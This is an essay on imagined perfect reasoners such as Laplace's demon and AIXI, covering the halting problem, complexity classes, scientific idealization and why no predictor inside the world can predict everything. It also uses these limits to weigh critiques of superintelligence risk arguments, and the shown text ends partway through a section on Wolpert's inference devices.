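# Imagined perfect reasoners and the limits of computation

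## The imagined perfect reasoners and four ways to be impossible

A perfect reasoner, in philosophy and computer science, is an imagined being that never lacks the facts, time or memory it needs to predict, learn or plan. Theorists use such beings to define flawless reasoning and measure real reasoners against it. Three examples recur. Laplace's demon knows every force and position in the universe and computes the whole past and future from them. AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a formal agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. The perfect planner knows the rules of its world and always finds the best course of action. A proof or a physical limit makes each of them impossible, but the obstacle is not the same for all three.

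The subject matters in practice because of superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some critics hold that people who fear such an AI have mistaken it for Laplace's demon. Whether the critics are right depends on what those people claim, and on which of the demon's powers are impossible and in what sense.

### Laplace's demon

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, all the forces of nature and the situation of every being in it, and can analyse all those data. One formula would then cover the largest bodies and the lightest atom, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes". Later writers, not Laplace, called this intelligence a "demon".

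He put the passage near the start of a book on probability to argue that chance reflects our ignorance. A molecule of vapour, he held, follows a path as fixed as a planet's and looks random only because we know too little. If one of three urns is full of black balls and the other two are full of white, the probability of drawing black from the third urn is one third for someone who knows nothing more. It rises to one half for someone who has learned that the first urn is white, and to certainty for someone who knows that the first two are. The probability changes with what the person knows, while the contents of the urn stay the same. The imagined intelligence would have no ignorance left, so it would not need probabilities.

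Laplace used Halley's comet to show how far people had got. Alexis Clairaut worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its orbit and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun around the beginning of April 1759. It did so in March, near enough for Laplace to count the forecast as confirmed. Even so, he called astronomy only a "feeble idea" of the intelligence he had in mind, and said the human mind "will always remain infinitely removed" from it.

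The idea was older than Laplace. Cicero wrote in 44 BC that a mortal who could survey the linkage of all causes would know everything to come, since time only unwinds like a rope. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers quotes him in *Laplace's Demon* (Bayesian Spectacles) and argues that Laplace added the explicit claim that the same intelligence could also recover the past. *Continuity, Causality and Determinism in Mathematical Physics* (van Strien, 2014) traces later versions through Maupertuis, Boscovich, Condorcet and d'Holbach. In 1770, d'Holbach imagined a geometrician who could show that every molecule in a whirlwind of dust moves exactly as it must, and he said much the same of every word and passion in a political revolution. Leibniz had been more careful in 1702. He thought a finite mind could predict everything if the world were a finite number of atoms under mechanical laws, but he denied that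 it was and concluded that only an infinite mind could do so.

The only ground Laplace gives for his claim is the principle of sufficient reason, that nothing begins without a cause. Van Strien argues that he was not reporting a result of Newtonian mechanics, though it is natural to read him that way. For that he would have needed a theorem that the equations of motion have exactly one solution for given starting conditions, which came later and holds only if the forces vary smoothly enough. He also left out velocities, although positions and forces alone do not determine where a planet goes next. Van Strien (2021) points out in *Was physics ever deterministic?* that Boscovich had listed position, speed and direction in 1758 and had required a continuous law of force. Laplace's looser version became the famous one, though only after Emil du Bois-Reymond popularised it in a lecture of 1872.

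### AIXI and the perfect planner

AIXI lacks the demon's knowledge. It doesn't know the rules of its environment, so it has to learn by repeatedly acting and receiving an observation and a reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, describes the method. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and initially gives more weight to simpler ones, meaning those that a shorter program can produce. It updates the weights after each observation, then picks the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining hypotheses. It needs no separate rule for curiosity, because it experiments whenever it expects the knowledge to earn more reward later. Although no computer can run AIXI, no agent does better on average across all these environments when the simpler ones count for more. A specialist may still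 beat it in a particular environment.

The perfect planner has nothing to learn. It is given the starting position, the available moves, their effects and the goal, and it returns the best plan. Finding that plan still takes work. In chess, both players know the rules and see the whole board, but that isn't enough for them to see the best move. Alan Turing called it a fallacy to assume that a mind which takes in a fact takes in all its consequences at the same moment, a remark that *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses as an epigraph. In theories of knowledge, philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. Faster machines help less than one might expect. Genewein and colleagues observe that naive brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, and that the gains have come from searching more cleverly.

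### What writers attribute to superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than itself. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also defines superintelligence by comparison with people, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

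In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think of intelligence as predicting and steering events. Their central claim, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* quotes, is that everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

The DeepMind report sets the most concrete standard. It describes a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

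Good, Bostrom and the DeepMind authors all define the machine by comparison with people, and Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional doesn't require a machine that knows everything. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence is "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list its limits: the speed of light, the energy computing uses, experiments that can't be rushed, imprecise measurements, problems that require explosively more computation as they grow, and questions that no program can answer.

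The best-known criticism, Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, looks odd against this background. It says that the disaster scenarios confuse a future general AI with Laplace's demon and picture a machine with "God-like omniscience and omnipotence". Pinker argues, reasonably, that a real system has to learn about objects and people one domain at a time, at the pace at which events unfold, and that all the data on the internet are still finite. But the DeepMind list includes the same limits, and it was drawn up by people who think machines may well come to outperform whole research fields. The limits are reasons to doubt that a machine could be omniscient, but not that it could outperform humans.

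Émile Torres made a harsher version of this complaint. In a detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now*, Torres accused Pinker of flogging "a small village of straw men". Pinker (2019) replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* that Torres had offered appeals to authority and no defence against the arguments.

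Reason's review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the same mistake about Yudkowsky and Soares when it says they assume that greater intelligence and speed translate into "omnipotent control". Their conclusion requires only a machine that wins a conflict with humanity, and chess programs beat every human player without playing perfect chess. Whether such an advantage carries over from chess to the world is a fair question, and the review is stronger on this point. It argues that markets and societies also predict and steer, so the machine would have to compete against them and could not solve the world like a puzzle.

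But some writers have come closer to the caricature. Heninger and Johnson (2023) report in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that people often assume, without saying so, that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power. A reader commenting at Understanding AI recalls Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that a "Bayesian superintelligence" with a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis. This is trivially true of AIXI, which starts with every computable hypothesis, but for a machine with a finite processor it is a bold guess about how quickly the right idea would come up.

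The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes a standard defence of the wilder stories. A chimp up a tree cannot foresee ladders or helicopters, and likewise something may look physically impossible to us only because we aren't smart enough to see how to do it. This is a sound warning about unforeseen means, but it doesn't work against a theorem, because a theorem also covers means that nobody has thought of.

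How far AI could surpass humans is a separate question from whether it could be omniscient, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected to treating both in one essay. The commenter gave the example of an AI that would not know everything even though it imitated ten trillion clever, conscientious people working together at a hundred times human speed.

### Turing machines, the halting problem and the cost of an answer

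Saying exactly what no machine can do requires a definition of "machine", which Turing gave in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and symbol under the head, the rules determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state the machine enters next. Given enough time and tape, this device can carry out any calculation that any known computer can. Most scientists also accept that it could simulate every physical process that uses finite resources, including those in brains, though the physicist Roger Penrose has disagreed. If they are right, any proof that Turing machines cannot do something also applies to every reasoner that anyone could build.

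Some programs finish and some run for ever. The halting problem is to find a program that can tell which, for every program and every input. Such a program would settle Goldbach's conjecture, because it could be applied to a program that tests the even numbers from four upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The conjecture is true if that program never halts and false if it does.

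Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt on that input. Suppose there were such a program, H. We could use it to write another, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. If D halts when given its own text, H must have output "runs for ever". If D runs for ever, H must have output "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

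A task of this kind is uncomputable, meaning that no program gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs, though many individual cases are easy. A program can still guess that another program runs forever, start running it, and change the guess to "halts" if it stops. The guess always ends up correct, but while the other program is still running, this method gives no way to tell whether the current guess is final. Tasks that can be solved by revising guesses until they settle on the right answer are called limit computable.

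Theorists use one impossible task to show that others are impossible by reduction, which means translating every instance of the first problem into an instance of the second. For example, if we delete the print commands from any program and add a line that prints "done" at each point where it would stop, the new program prints "done" exactly when the original halts. So anyone who could always predict whether a program will ever print "done" could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

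Most tasks of practical interest are computable, so the question is how much computation they take. Aaronson compares the gap between feasible and infeasible computations to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Complexity theorists ask how the number of steps grows with the problem size, n. At n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs ten thousand, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. Theorists sort problems into classes by this rate of growth.

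The class P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time, that is, within a fixed power of n steps, such as putting a guest list in alphabetical order. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. The usual example is Sudoku on an ever larger grid. Reductions work here too. A planner who has to seat guests at three tables and keep enemies apart can quickly translate the task into a large Sudoku, so a fast method for Sudoku would give a fast method for seating plans. If P and NP were the same class, solving would never be much harder than checking. Aaronson reported in 2011 that essentially all complexity theorists assume, without a proof, that the two differ.

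PSPACE allows any amount of time but only a polynomial amount of memory. One problem in PSPACE comes from a game in which players take turns naming a place that begins with the last letter of the previous one, with no repeats. The problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win from a given list of names. A computer can try one line of play, then reuse the same memory for the next, and no line is longer than the list because every move uses up a name. This takes little memory, but every known method takes an enormous number of steps. EXPTIME allows exponential time, and it includes chess if we let the board and the number of pieces grow and drop the rules that cut long games short. Positions can then recur, and a forced win may take exponentially many moves. Each of these classes contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME and that this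 large-board version of chess is outside P.

All of this concerns worst-case hardness, the most difficult instances as the size grows. A phone solves a newspaper Sudoku at once.

### Four ways to be impossible

A description may contradict itself, so that nothing in any world could fit it. For example, no forecaster can correctly announce which of two lamps a device will light if the device detects the announcement and lights the other one. Neither more knowledge nor a faster computer would help. *Laplace Meets Gödel* (Ismael 2024) argues that no Laplacian demon could exist inside the world, whatever the laws of physics turn out to be, and David Wolpert has proved theorems with similar implications. A demon that watched from outside the world and announced nothing would avoid the contradiction in the lamp example.

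Something can be uncomputable without being contradictory. A complete table of which programs halt contains no contradiction, since every program either stops or does not, and so each entry has a definite value. But no program can fill in the whole table. AIXI is likewise a well-defined mathematical object that no computer can run, however fast.

Other tasks would be simple for anyone who had the facts, but nobody can get them. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach us, so no one on Earth can know whether a flare began on the Sun five minutes ago. Predicting the future as Laplace's demon does would require the exact state of every particle, and every instrument has finite precision. Heninger and Johnson argue that nearly exact data would not be enough in a chaotic system, because small errors grow exponentially. They say that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than guesses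 from the historical climate record.

Last, a task may be computable, with all the data to hand, and still require more computation than any available computer could perform. Kurt Gödel gave the standard example in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson retells. The problem is to decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A machine can do this by trying every string up to that length, but at n = 1000 there are at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings to try, even with an alphabet of two symbols, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the search finished. Gödel also saw that this argument covers only one method, and that a far better one might exist. A theorem rules out any polynomial-time method for large-board chess, but for Sudoku this is only conjectured. The perfect planner fails mostly for lack of computing power, and how badly it fails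 depends on the kind of world it has to plan in.

An impossible reasoner is easy to imagine because a phrase such as "it computes the future" names the result and leaves out the steps, one of which would fail. People can picture the demon having the answer without picturing the measurement or calculation that would go wrong.

Something can be unbuilt without being impossible in any of the four ways. Nobody had built an aeroplane in 1900, but no theorem ruled one out. It needed a light enough engine and a way to steer, and work and money supplied both within a few years. As far as anyone has shown, many feats that people expect or fear from a superintelligence are in the same position. Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell from their list of limits whether such a machine could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. To call either impossible, a critic would have to find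 the step that fails.

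## Harmless and impossible idealizations in science

A perfect reasoner may still be useful to think with even if we can prove that it cannot exist. Scientists often work with impossible objects. Physics students slide blocks down frictionless planes, geneticists calculate with infinitely large populations, and chemists start from a gas whose molecules take up no room. Philosophers call this idealization, the deliberate simplification or distortion of something complicated to make it easier to handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists both frictionless planes and omniscient, fully rational agents as familiar examples. Scientists accept the frictionless plane even though it doesn't exist, but we need some way to check whether the omniscient agent deserves the same tolerance.

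### Why scientists use falsehoods

Scientists usually idealize because the truth is too hard to calculate with. In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin called such simplifications Galilean idealizations, after Galileo's habit of simplifying any situation that was too difficult to tackle whole. He argued that they are justified because scientists can later remove the distortions one at a time and see what changes.

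One of his examples was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which Luo and Chua (2026) revisit in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*. Bohr treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy and assumed the electron obeyed Newton's mechanics, although electrons near the nucleus move fast enough for relativity to matter. A few years later, Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to the model. His version predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, which Bohr's had missed, and it reduces to Bohr's when the electron is slow compared with light. So Bohr's main results did not depend on the false assumption that relativity could be ignored.

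The ideal gas works the same way. Its law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas (R is a constant), and it assumes that the molecules have no size and do not attract one another. Van der Waals's equation puts both things back:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here b stands for the room the molecules take up and a for the attraction between them. If both are zero, the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre tank, the two equations agree to within half a per cent. If the same gas is compressed into half a litre, the ideal law gives about 50 bar and van der Waals's equation about 40. By comparing them, a chemist learns that the false law is safe at low pressure and high temperature.

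Van der Waals's molecules are still featureless hard spheres, though, and some philosophers think McMullin's picture is too neat. Knuuttila and Morgan's *Deidealization* (2019) calls the idea of simply reversing an idealization "overly simplified and frequently misguided". Scientists don't start with the whole truth and remove parts of it, so they have no whole truth to return to. Luo and Chua grant this but reply that scientists need only a less false model to check a more false one. That seems right, since Sommerfeld didn't need to know what was inside a proton to improve Bohr's model of the atom.

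Scientists also don't always intend to remove the falsehood. Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), uses "Galilean" only for distortions that scientists introduce for convenience and hope to remove. In minimalist idealization, scientists include only the few causes that make something happen, and they may leave the rest out permanently because the extra detail would explain nothing. In multiple-models idealization, they keep several models of the same thing, each false in a different way, because no single model serves every purpose.

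The infinite population can be a Galilean or a minimalist idealization, depending on why a geneticist uses it. It leaves out drift, the chance changes in how common a gene variant is in a real population. If half the copies of a gene are of one variant, drift typically moves that share by about 3.5 percentage points per generation among 100 animals, and by about 0.035 points among a million. The idealization is Galilean if the geneticist plans to add drift later, and minimalist if they leave it out permanently because they only want to know what natural selection does.

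Weisberg sorts idealizations by what scientists want from them. That doesn't tell us whether anything real comes close to the ideal.

### Norton's capsules, ellipsoids and spheres

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes an approximation, which is an inexact description of the thing we are studying, from an idealization, which is a second thing, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the first inexactly. For example, early in a stone's fall through thin air, its speed is very nearly gt, the acceleration due to gravity multiplied by the time. That description is an approximation because it refers only to the stone we are studying. A second stone, falling in a vacuum at a speed of exactly gt, would be an idealization of the first.

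With stones it makes no difference whether we talk of approximations or idealizations, but with bacteria it does. A colony that keeps doubling follows an exponential law, n(t) = n(0)e^(kt), which gets more accurate as the colony grows because it matters less that bacteria come in whole numbers. But the law would not become exactly true of an infinite colony, since it would then reduce to infinity equals infinity. The law is therefore a good approximation with no corresponding idealization.

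Norton's clearest cases are geometrical. Each starts with a ball of radius 1. In the first, the ball stretches into a capsule, a cylinder of length a with a half-ball on each end. Its surface area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3. In the second, the ball stretches evenly in one direction into a cigar-shaped ellipsoid of half-length a. Its volume is 4πa/3, and its surface area approaches π²a as a grows. In the third, the ball expands until its radius is a. The table gives the surface area divided by the volume in each case.

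| a | Capsule | Ellipsoid | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.571 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 2.118 | 2.367 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 2.013 | 2.356 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 2.001 | 2.356 | 0.003 |
| Number the ratio tends to | 2 | 3π/4 ≈ 2.356 | 0 |
| Shape in the limit | infinite cylinder | infinite cylinder | none |
| Ratio for that shape | 2 | 2 | none |

An infinite cylinder of radius 1 has infinite area and infinite volume, so Norton defines its ratio of area to volume using finite slices. A slice of length L has an outer surface of 2πL and a volume of πL, so the ratio is 2. The capsules' ratio also approaches 2 as they get longer, because their rounded ends make up less and less of the total area and volume. An engineer who needed the ratio for a very long capsule could safely use the infinite cylinder's.

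The ellipsoids also approach an infinite cylinder as they lengthen, in the sense that the radius at any fixed distance from the middle approaches 1. But their ratio of surface area to volume never gets near 2, because every ellipsoid tapers along its whole length and the thinner parts have more surface for their volume. Halfway from the middle to the tip, the radius is 0.87 whether the ellipsoid is ten units long or a million. The taper vanishes only in the infinite shape, where the ratio jumps from 3π/4 to 2. Using the infinite cylinder to estimate the ratio for a long ellipsoid would give an error of about 15 per cent, and lengthening the ellipsoid would not remove it.

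As a ball grows without limit, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches zero, but the ball doesn't approach any final shape. The surface of an infinitely large ball would consist of points infinitely far from its centre, and there are no such points. Zero is a good approximation to the ratio for a huge ball, but no ball has a ratio of exactly zero.

### The approach-to-the-limit test

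Norton's shapes suggest two tests for any idealization. The first is whether a series of possible systems comes ever closer to the ideal. The second is whether the property we care about, measured along that series, approaches the value it has in the ideal. Capsules pass both tests, ellipsoids fail the second, and balls fail the first because there is no ideal for them to approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Laymon proposed a similar requirement in 1991, that a system's behaviour come closer to the ideal behaviour whenever its properties come closer to the ideal properties.

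The frictionless plane is a harmless idealization because polishing a real plane brings its behaviour closer to the ideal. A block sliding down a slope at angle θ accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where μ is the coefficient of friction. On a 30-degree slope, the acceleration is 4.05 metres per second squared when μ is 0.1, 4.82 when μ is 0.01 and 4.89 when μ is 0.001, approaching the frictionless value of 4.90.

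But the same idealization can fail for a different property. A puck sent across level ice at 10 metres per second stops after about 510 metres if μ is 0.01, and after about 5 kilometres if μ is 0.001. With any friction at all it eventually stops, but with none it would slide forever. The frictionless model therefore predicts the puck's speed after ten seconds well, but gets wrong whether it ever comes to rest. Whether an idealization is harmless depends on what we want to learn from it.

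### Can a kettle boil?

Phase transitions, such as boiling, are the hard case. Thermodynamics represents them as sudden jumps or kinks in quantities like density. Statistical mechanics, which explains the same quantities by the behaviour of molecules, calculates them from a sum with one term for each possible arrangement of the molecules. Each term changes smoothly with temperature, so a finite sum of them does too. Nothing made of finitely many molecules can therefore have a true jump or kink, which means that water in a kettle cannot boil by the thermodynamic definition. The jumps do appear in what physicists call the thermodynamic limit, where they let the number of molecules go to infinity while keeping the density fixed.

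Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, argues that physics cannot do without the infinite system. He counts frictionless planes as "controllable", since theory tells us how to correct for a little friction. At a critical point, where the difference between two phases disappears, he thinks no such correction is available. The jumps are real features of the world, in his view, and a smooth curve does not represent a jump, however steep it gets. He also points out that the order of the steps matters. Physicists who make the system infinite first and then approach the critical temperature find a transition. If they approach the temperature first, they never do, however many molecules they add afterwards. (The puck behaves like this too: remove the friction first and it never stops, wait first and it always has.)

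Batterman's other example is a dripping tap. The equations for a continuous fluid break down at the instant the neck of water snaps, but they correctly predict its shape just before and after. Drops that form in different ways have the same shape at the break. A calculation that followed every molecule would obscure this similarity.

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, replies with a model magnet made of small spins that point up or down. As an outside magnetic field changes slowly from down to up, a single spin's average direction follows it along a gentle S-curve. In a larger magnet, neighbouring spins hold one another in place, so the magnet resists for longer and then flips within a narrower range of field strengths. The curve gets steeper without bound as the number of spins grows, but it has a break only when there are infinitely many.

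The curve has no break for any finite magnet but has one for the infinite magnet, which looks mysterious. Butterfield holds that the mystery comes from looking only at whether the curve has a break. The strength of magnetisation at a given field strength approaches the infinite magnet's value as the magnets get larger. He endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system has a phase transition if the corresponding infinite one has a kink or jump and the finite system is large enough, where "large enough" is vague, as ordinary words like "boil" are.

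Norton goes further and argues that an experiment establishing a true jump in a pot of water would refute the theory that water consists of finitely many molecules. He also distrusts the infinite systems themselves. An infinite row of weights joined by springs can start moving from complete rest with nothing to set it off, violating conservation of energy, which no finite row does. On his account, physicists use the infinite limit as an approximation by taking the limits of properties of finite systems, and they gain nothing by also supposing that an infinite system has those limiting properties.

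Most of the later literature disagrees with Batterman. *Not Quite Killing It* (2025) names five works that argue the infinite system is not essential, and *Criticality Beyond Nonanalyticity* (2026) describes a way to identify phase transitions directly in finite systems, with the usual theory as its large-scale limit. Butterfield reports that Batterman later called his talk of real singularities "rather sloppy" in substance and came to prefer the phrase "qualitative change".

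Batterman can still argue that physicists need the infinite limit to explain why very different materials behave alike near their critical points. Their explanation uses renormalization, a method that repeatedly groups particles into blocks and treats each block as one particle. Norton answers that the grouping makes sense only if the number of particles is finite, and that the infinite system appears only as the end point of a diagram. Norton's answer seems stronger. The infinite system passes the test for anything a thermometer or pressure gauge could measure, but fails it for the existence of a perfectly sharp break.

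Butterfield also observes that if a gas kept gaining molecules, it would become so large that gravity and the curvature of space would make the model false while the number of molecules was still finite. This does no harm for boiling, since the behaviour we want already appears in a kettle. But it matters for reasoners, because a property has to get close to its ideal value in systems that could exist.

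### The ideally rational believer

Suppose a friend multiplies two prime numbers and tells you only the product, 8,633. You probably don't know which two primes they used. You could find out by dividing 8,633 by each prime in order until you reached the twenty-fourth, 89, which gives 97. The answer follows from what you already know, but you don't have it until you do the divisions.

The ideally rational believer of logic and probability theory would know at once that 8,633 equals 89 × 97. In the standard logic of knowledge, a person knows whatever is true in every situation that their information leaves open. Since the equation is true in every possible situation, everyone counts as knowing it. Probability theory similarly requires full confidence in every logical truth, and the usual applications extend this to arithmetic. This idealization is called logical omniscience. An ideal believer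 knows every theorem but may still be ignorant of ordinary facts such as the weather.

In one respect, a series of possible reasoners can approach this believer. A program can work through all possible proofs from some set of axioms, shortest first, and list what they prove. In the logic that mathematicians normally use, every consequence of the axioms has a proof, so a reasoner running this program will reach any single consequence if it has enough time.

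A reasoner that lists the consequences of its axioms one by one never knows all of them. At every stage, the list is finite and infinitely many consequences are missing. If a statement does not follow from the axioms, its absence from the list never proves this, because it could still appear later. Like the halting problem, the question of whether a statement follows from the axioms is only limit computable.

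A reasoner who tried to factor a 600-digit number by testing every possible divisor could need about 10³⁰⁰ divisions. Better methods greatly reduce that number, but the ideal believer needs no steps at all. A real kettle is large enough to behave much like the infinite system physicists use to model boiling, whereas even the best reasoner that could exist may be far from the ideal on a question like this.

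### Can an unreachable ideal still guide anyone?

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak thought that perfect consistency is an impossible idealization. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), he imagined a computer that checks one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Each line is one combination of true and false beliefs, so each added belief doubles the number of lines. Even after twenty billion years, the computer would not have finished checking whether 138 logically independent beliefs are consistent. People hold far more than 138 beliefs, so a theory that requires all their beliefs to be consistent does not describe them. Cherniak proposed that a rational agent has to draw some of the useful conclusions from its beliefs, but not all.

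His figure is less decisive than it sounds, because it applies to one slow method, and other methods often settle much larger cases. But the underlying complaint still holds, since any belief has endless trivial consequences, and it would be foolish to stop in a burning building to deduce more of them.

David Christensen took the other side in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), arguing that a standard for judging beliefs can be correct even though no human could meet it. Engineers have a similar standard for heat engines. No engine running between a boiler at 500 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin can turn more than 40 per cent of the heat into work. A real engine gets close to that limit only by running ever more slowly, and one that reached it would deliver no power. The limit is still a sensible standard for judging engines.

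An ideal that real thinkers can't reach can help them only if they benefit from getting closer to it, and Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that they do. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and 60 per cent confident that it won't, which is incoherent because the two should add up to 100 per cent. If this person pays 60 pence for each of two bets, one that pays a pound if it rains and one that pays a pound if it doesn't, they lose 20 pence whatever the weather. If they were 55 per cent confident of each and paid 55 pence per bet, they would still be incoherent but would lose only 10 pence. At 50 per cent they would lose nothing. Their inaccuracy, on a common measure that adds up the squared errors, also falls from 0.52 to 0.505 to 0.5, whether or not it rains.

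Some steps toward the ideal make a person's reasoning worse. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. A person who holds two incompatible beliefs without noticing is fairly safe from this as long as they deduce little. If they gained perfect powers of deduction but kept the contradiction, they would believe everything. Staffel could answer that this person has not come closer to the ideal, if closeness depends on all their beliefs together. That may be right, but then "reason more like the ideal believer" is poor advice for someone who can improve only one part of their thinking at a time.

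The ideal believer is defensible as a standard for judging reasoning, but much less reliable as a prediction of what a clever reasoner will do. RSA encryption, introduced in the 1970s, depends on publishing the product of two large primes and keeping the primes secret. Anyone who modelled eavesdroppers as ideally rational would have concluded that they could work out the primes from the product and read every message.

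## Why no predictor inside the world can predict everything in it

An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could work out the two primes and read the message. The same power would be no help against the device that always lights the lamp a forecaster didn't announce. A simple version is a single lamp with a red bulb, a green bulb and two buttons marked "red" and "green". At noon a predictor presses one button to announce which bulb will light a minute later. But the wires are crossed, so the red button lights the green bulb and the green button lights the red one. The announcement will be wrong however much the predictor knows or calculates beforehand.

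If P is the colour announced and A is the colour of the bulb that lights, a correct prediction needs P = A, but the wiring guarantees that A = not-P. Neither colour can satisfy both conditions. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) set the problem out this way in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* and stress that nothing in it is random. If the predictor's makers programmed it to press "red" whenever it finds no consistent answer, the green bulb will light, and anyone who knows about the program can predict this. Even the predictor can know it and could write "green" in a notebook, but if it pressed the green button, the red bulb would light.

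The lamp needs no mind or free will. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) uses a similar box of lights and points out that any system that turns one of two inputs into one of two outputs can do the same job. Josef Rukavicka's *Rejection of Laplace's Demon* (2014) uses Turing machines to argue against the demon, but it assumes free will. A determinist can reject that assumption, but can hardly deny that a device can be wired to do the opposite of what is predicted.

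Izolda Takács draws a stronger conclusion from paradoxes of this kind, that determinism contradicts itself and that no omniscient predictor could exist even outside the physical world. The lamp example doesn't support this conclusion, because it rules out only a correct announcement. A history in which the predictor presses "red" and the green bulb lights is consistent, and exact laws could fix every step of it.

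### Popper, Scriven and the race to finish first

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even in classical physics, which has no quantum chance, a predictor inside the world can't predict all of the future. Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in his work, two of which rest on the claim that a physical predictor can't hold a full enough description of itself. This claim isn't obvious, since a program can print its own complete text. It is harder for a predictor to describe the state it will be in when it finishes, because predicting changes that state.

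Popper's other argument uses Gödel's theorem that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer to predict whether it would later be able to tell if the information it held at that later time was consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a computer that answers every such mathematical question with an error message. The error message is a physical event that the computer could easily predict.

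Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, replaced the lamp with a person who wants above all to prove the forecaster wrong, as someone might in a card game or a war, where surprising an opponent can be worth more than any difference between the available moves. Nobody tells them the forecast, but they know what information the forecaster has and can deduce whatever follows from it. If that information implied that they would choose option 1, they would deduce this and choose option 2 instead. The information therefore cannot correctly imply that they will choose option 1, or any other option.

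Scriven used an experiment to argue that a person could defy even a forecaster who knew everything about them. Someone guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an omniscient psychologist would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024.

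In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson identified a hidden premise, that the forecaster and the evader can both finish calculating. They allowed both sides perfect data and perfect reliability but denied this premise. To predict what the evader will do, the forecaster has to work through the evader's calculation, and the evader has to reproduce the forecaster's. Suppose each needs at least one step more than the other takes. If the forecaster takes a million steps, the evader needs at least 1,000,001, but then the forecaster needed at least 1,000,002. No pair of numbers meets both requirements, so they can't both finish. If only the forecaster finishes, the forecast comes true because the evader never learns it, and if the forecaster doesn't finish, it can only guess.

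Lewis and Richardson thought the premise had escaped notice because "both can do enough calculation" is ambiguous. For any given evader, some forecaster could do enough, and for any given forecaster, some evader could, but it doesn't follow that the two could both do enough against each other. Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, proves something similar for programs that learn over many rounds, in a contest he calls an arms race in computing resources. For a given limit on computing time, there is a predictor that learns to predict every evader within the limit, and an evader that learns to escape every predictor within it.

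This reply defeats Scriven's claim that some person is unpredictable to every possible forecaster. Lewis and Richardson still accept that for every possible forecaster there is some person it can't predict, which rules out a forecaster that can predict everyone.

The lamp also avoids the race, because it receives the announcement at noon and has nothing to calculate. A predictor could predict the lamp correctly only by making its announcement too late for the current to reach the bulb, and Rummens and Cuypers reasonably say that this would hardly count as predicting. They rule it out by fixing the time of the announcement in advance.

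### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved theorems to replace examples such as the lamps and stubborn people. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, restated them more simply. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. X(u) is the device's setup in history u, including the question it faces. Y(u) is its answer, 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and each answer occurs in at least one history. Both are functions of the whole history because the device is part of it.

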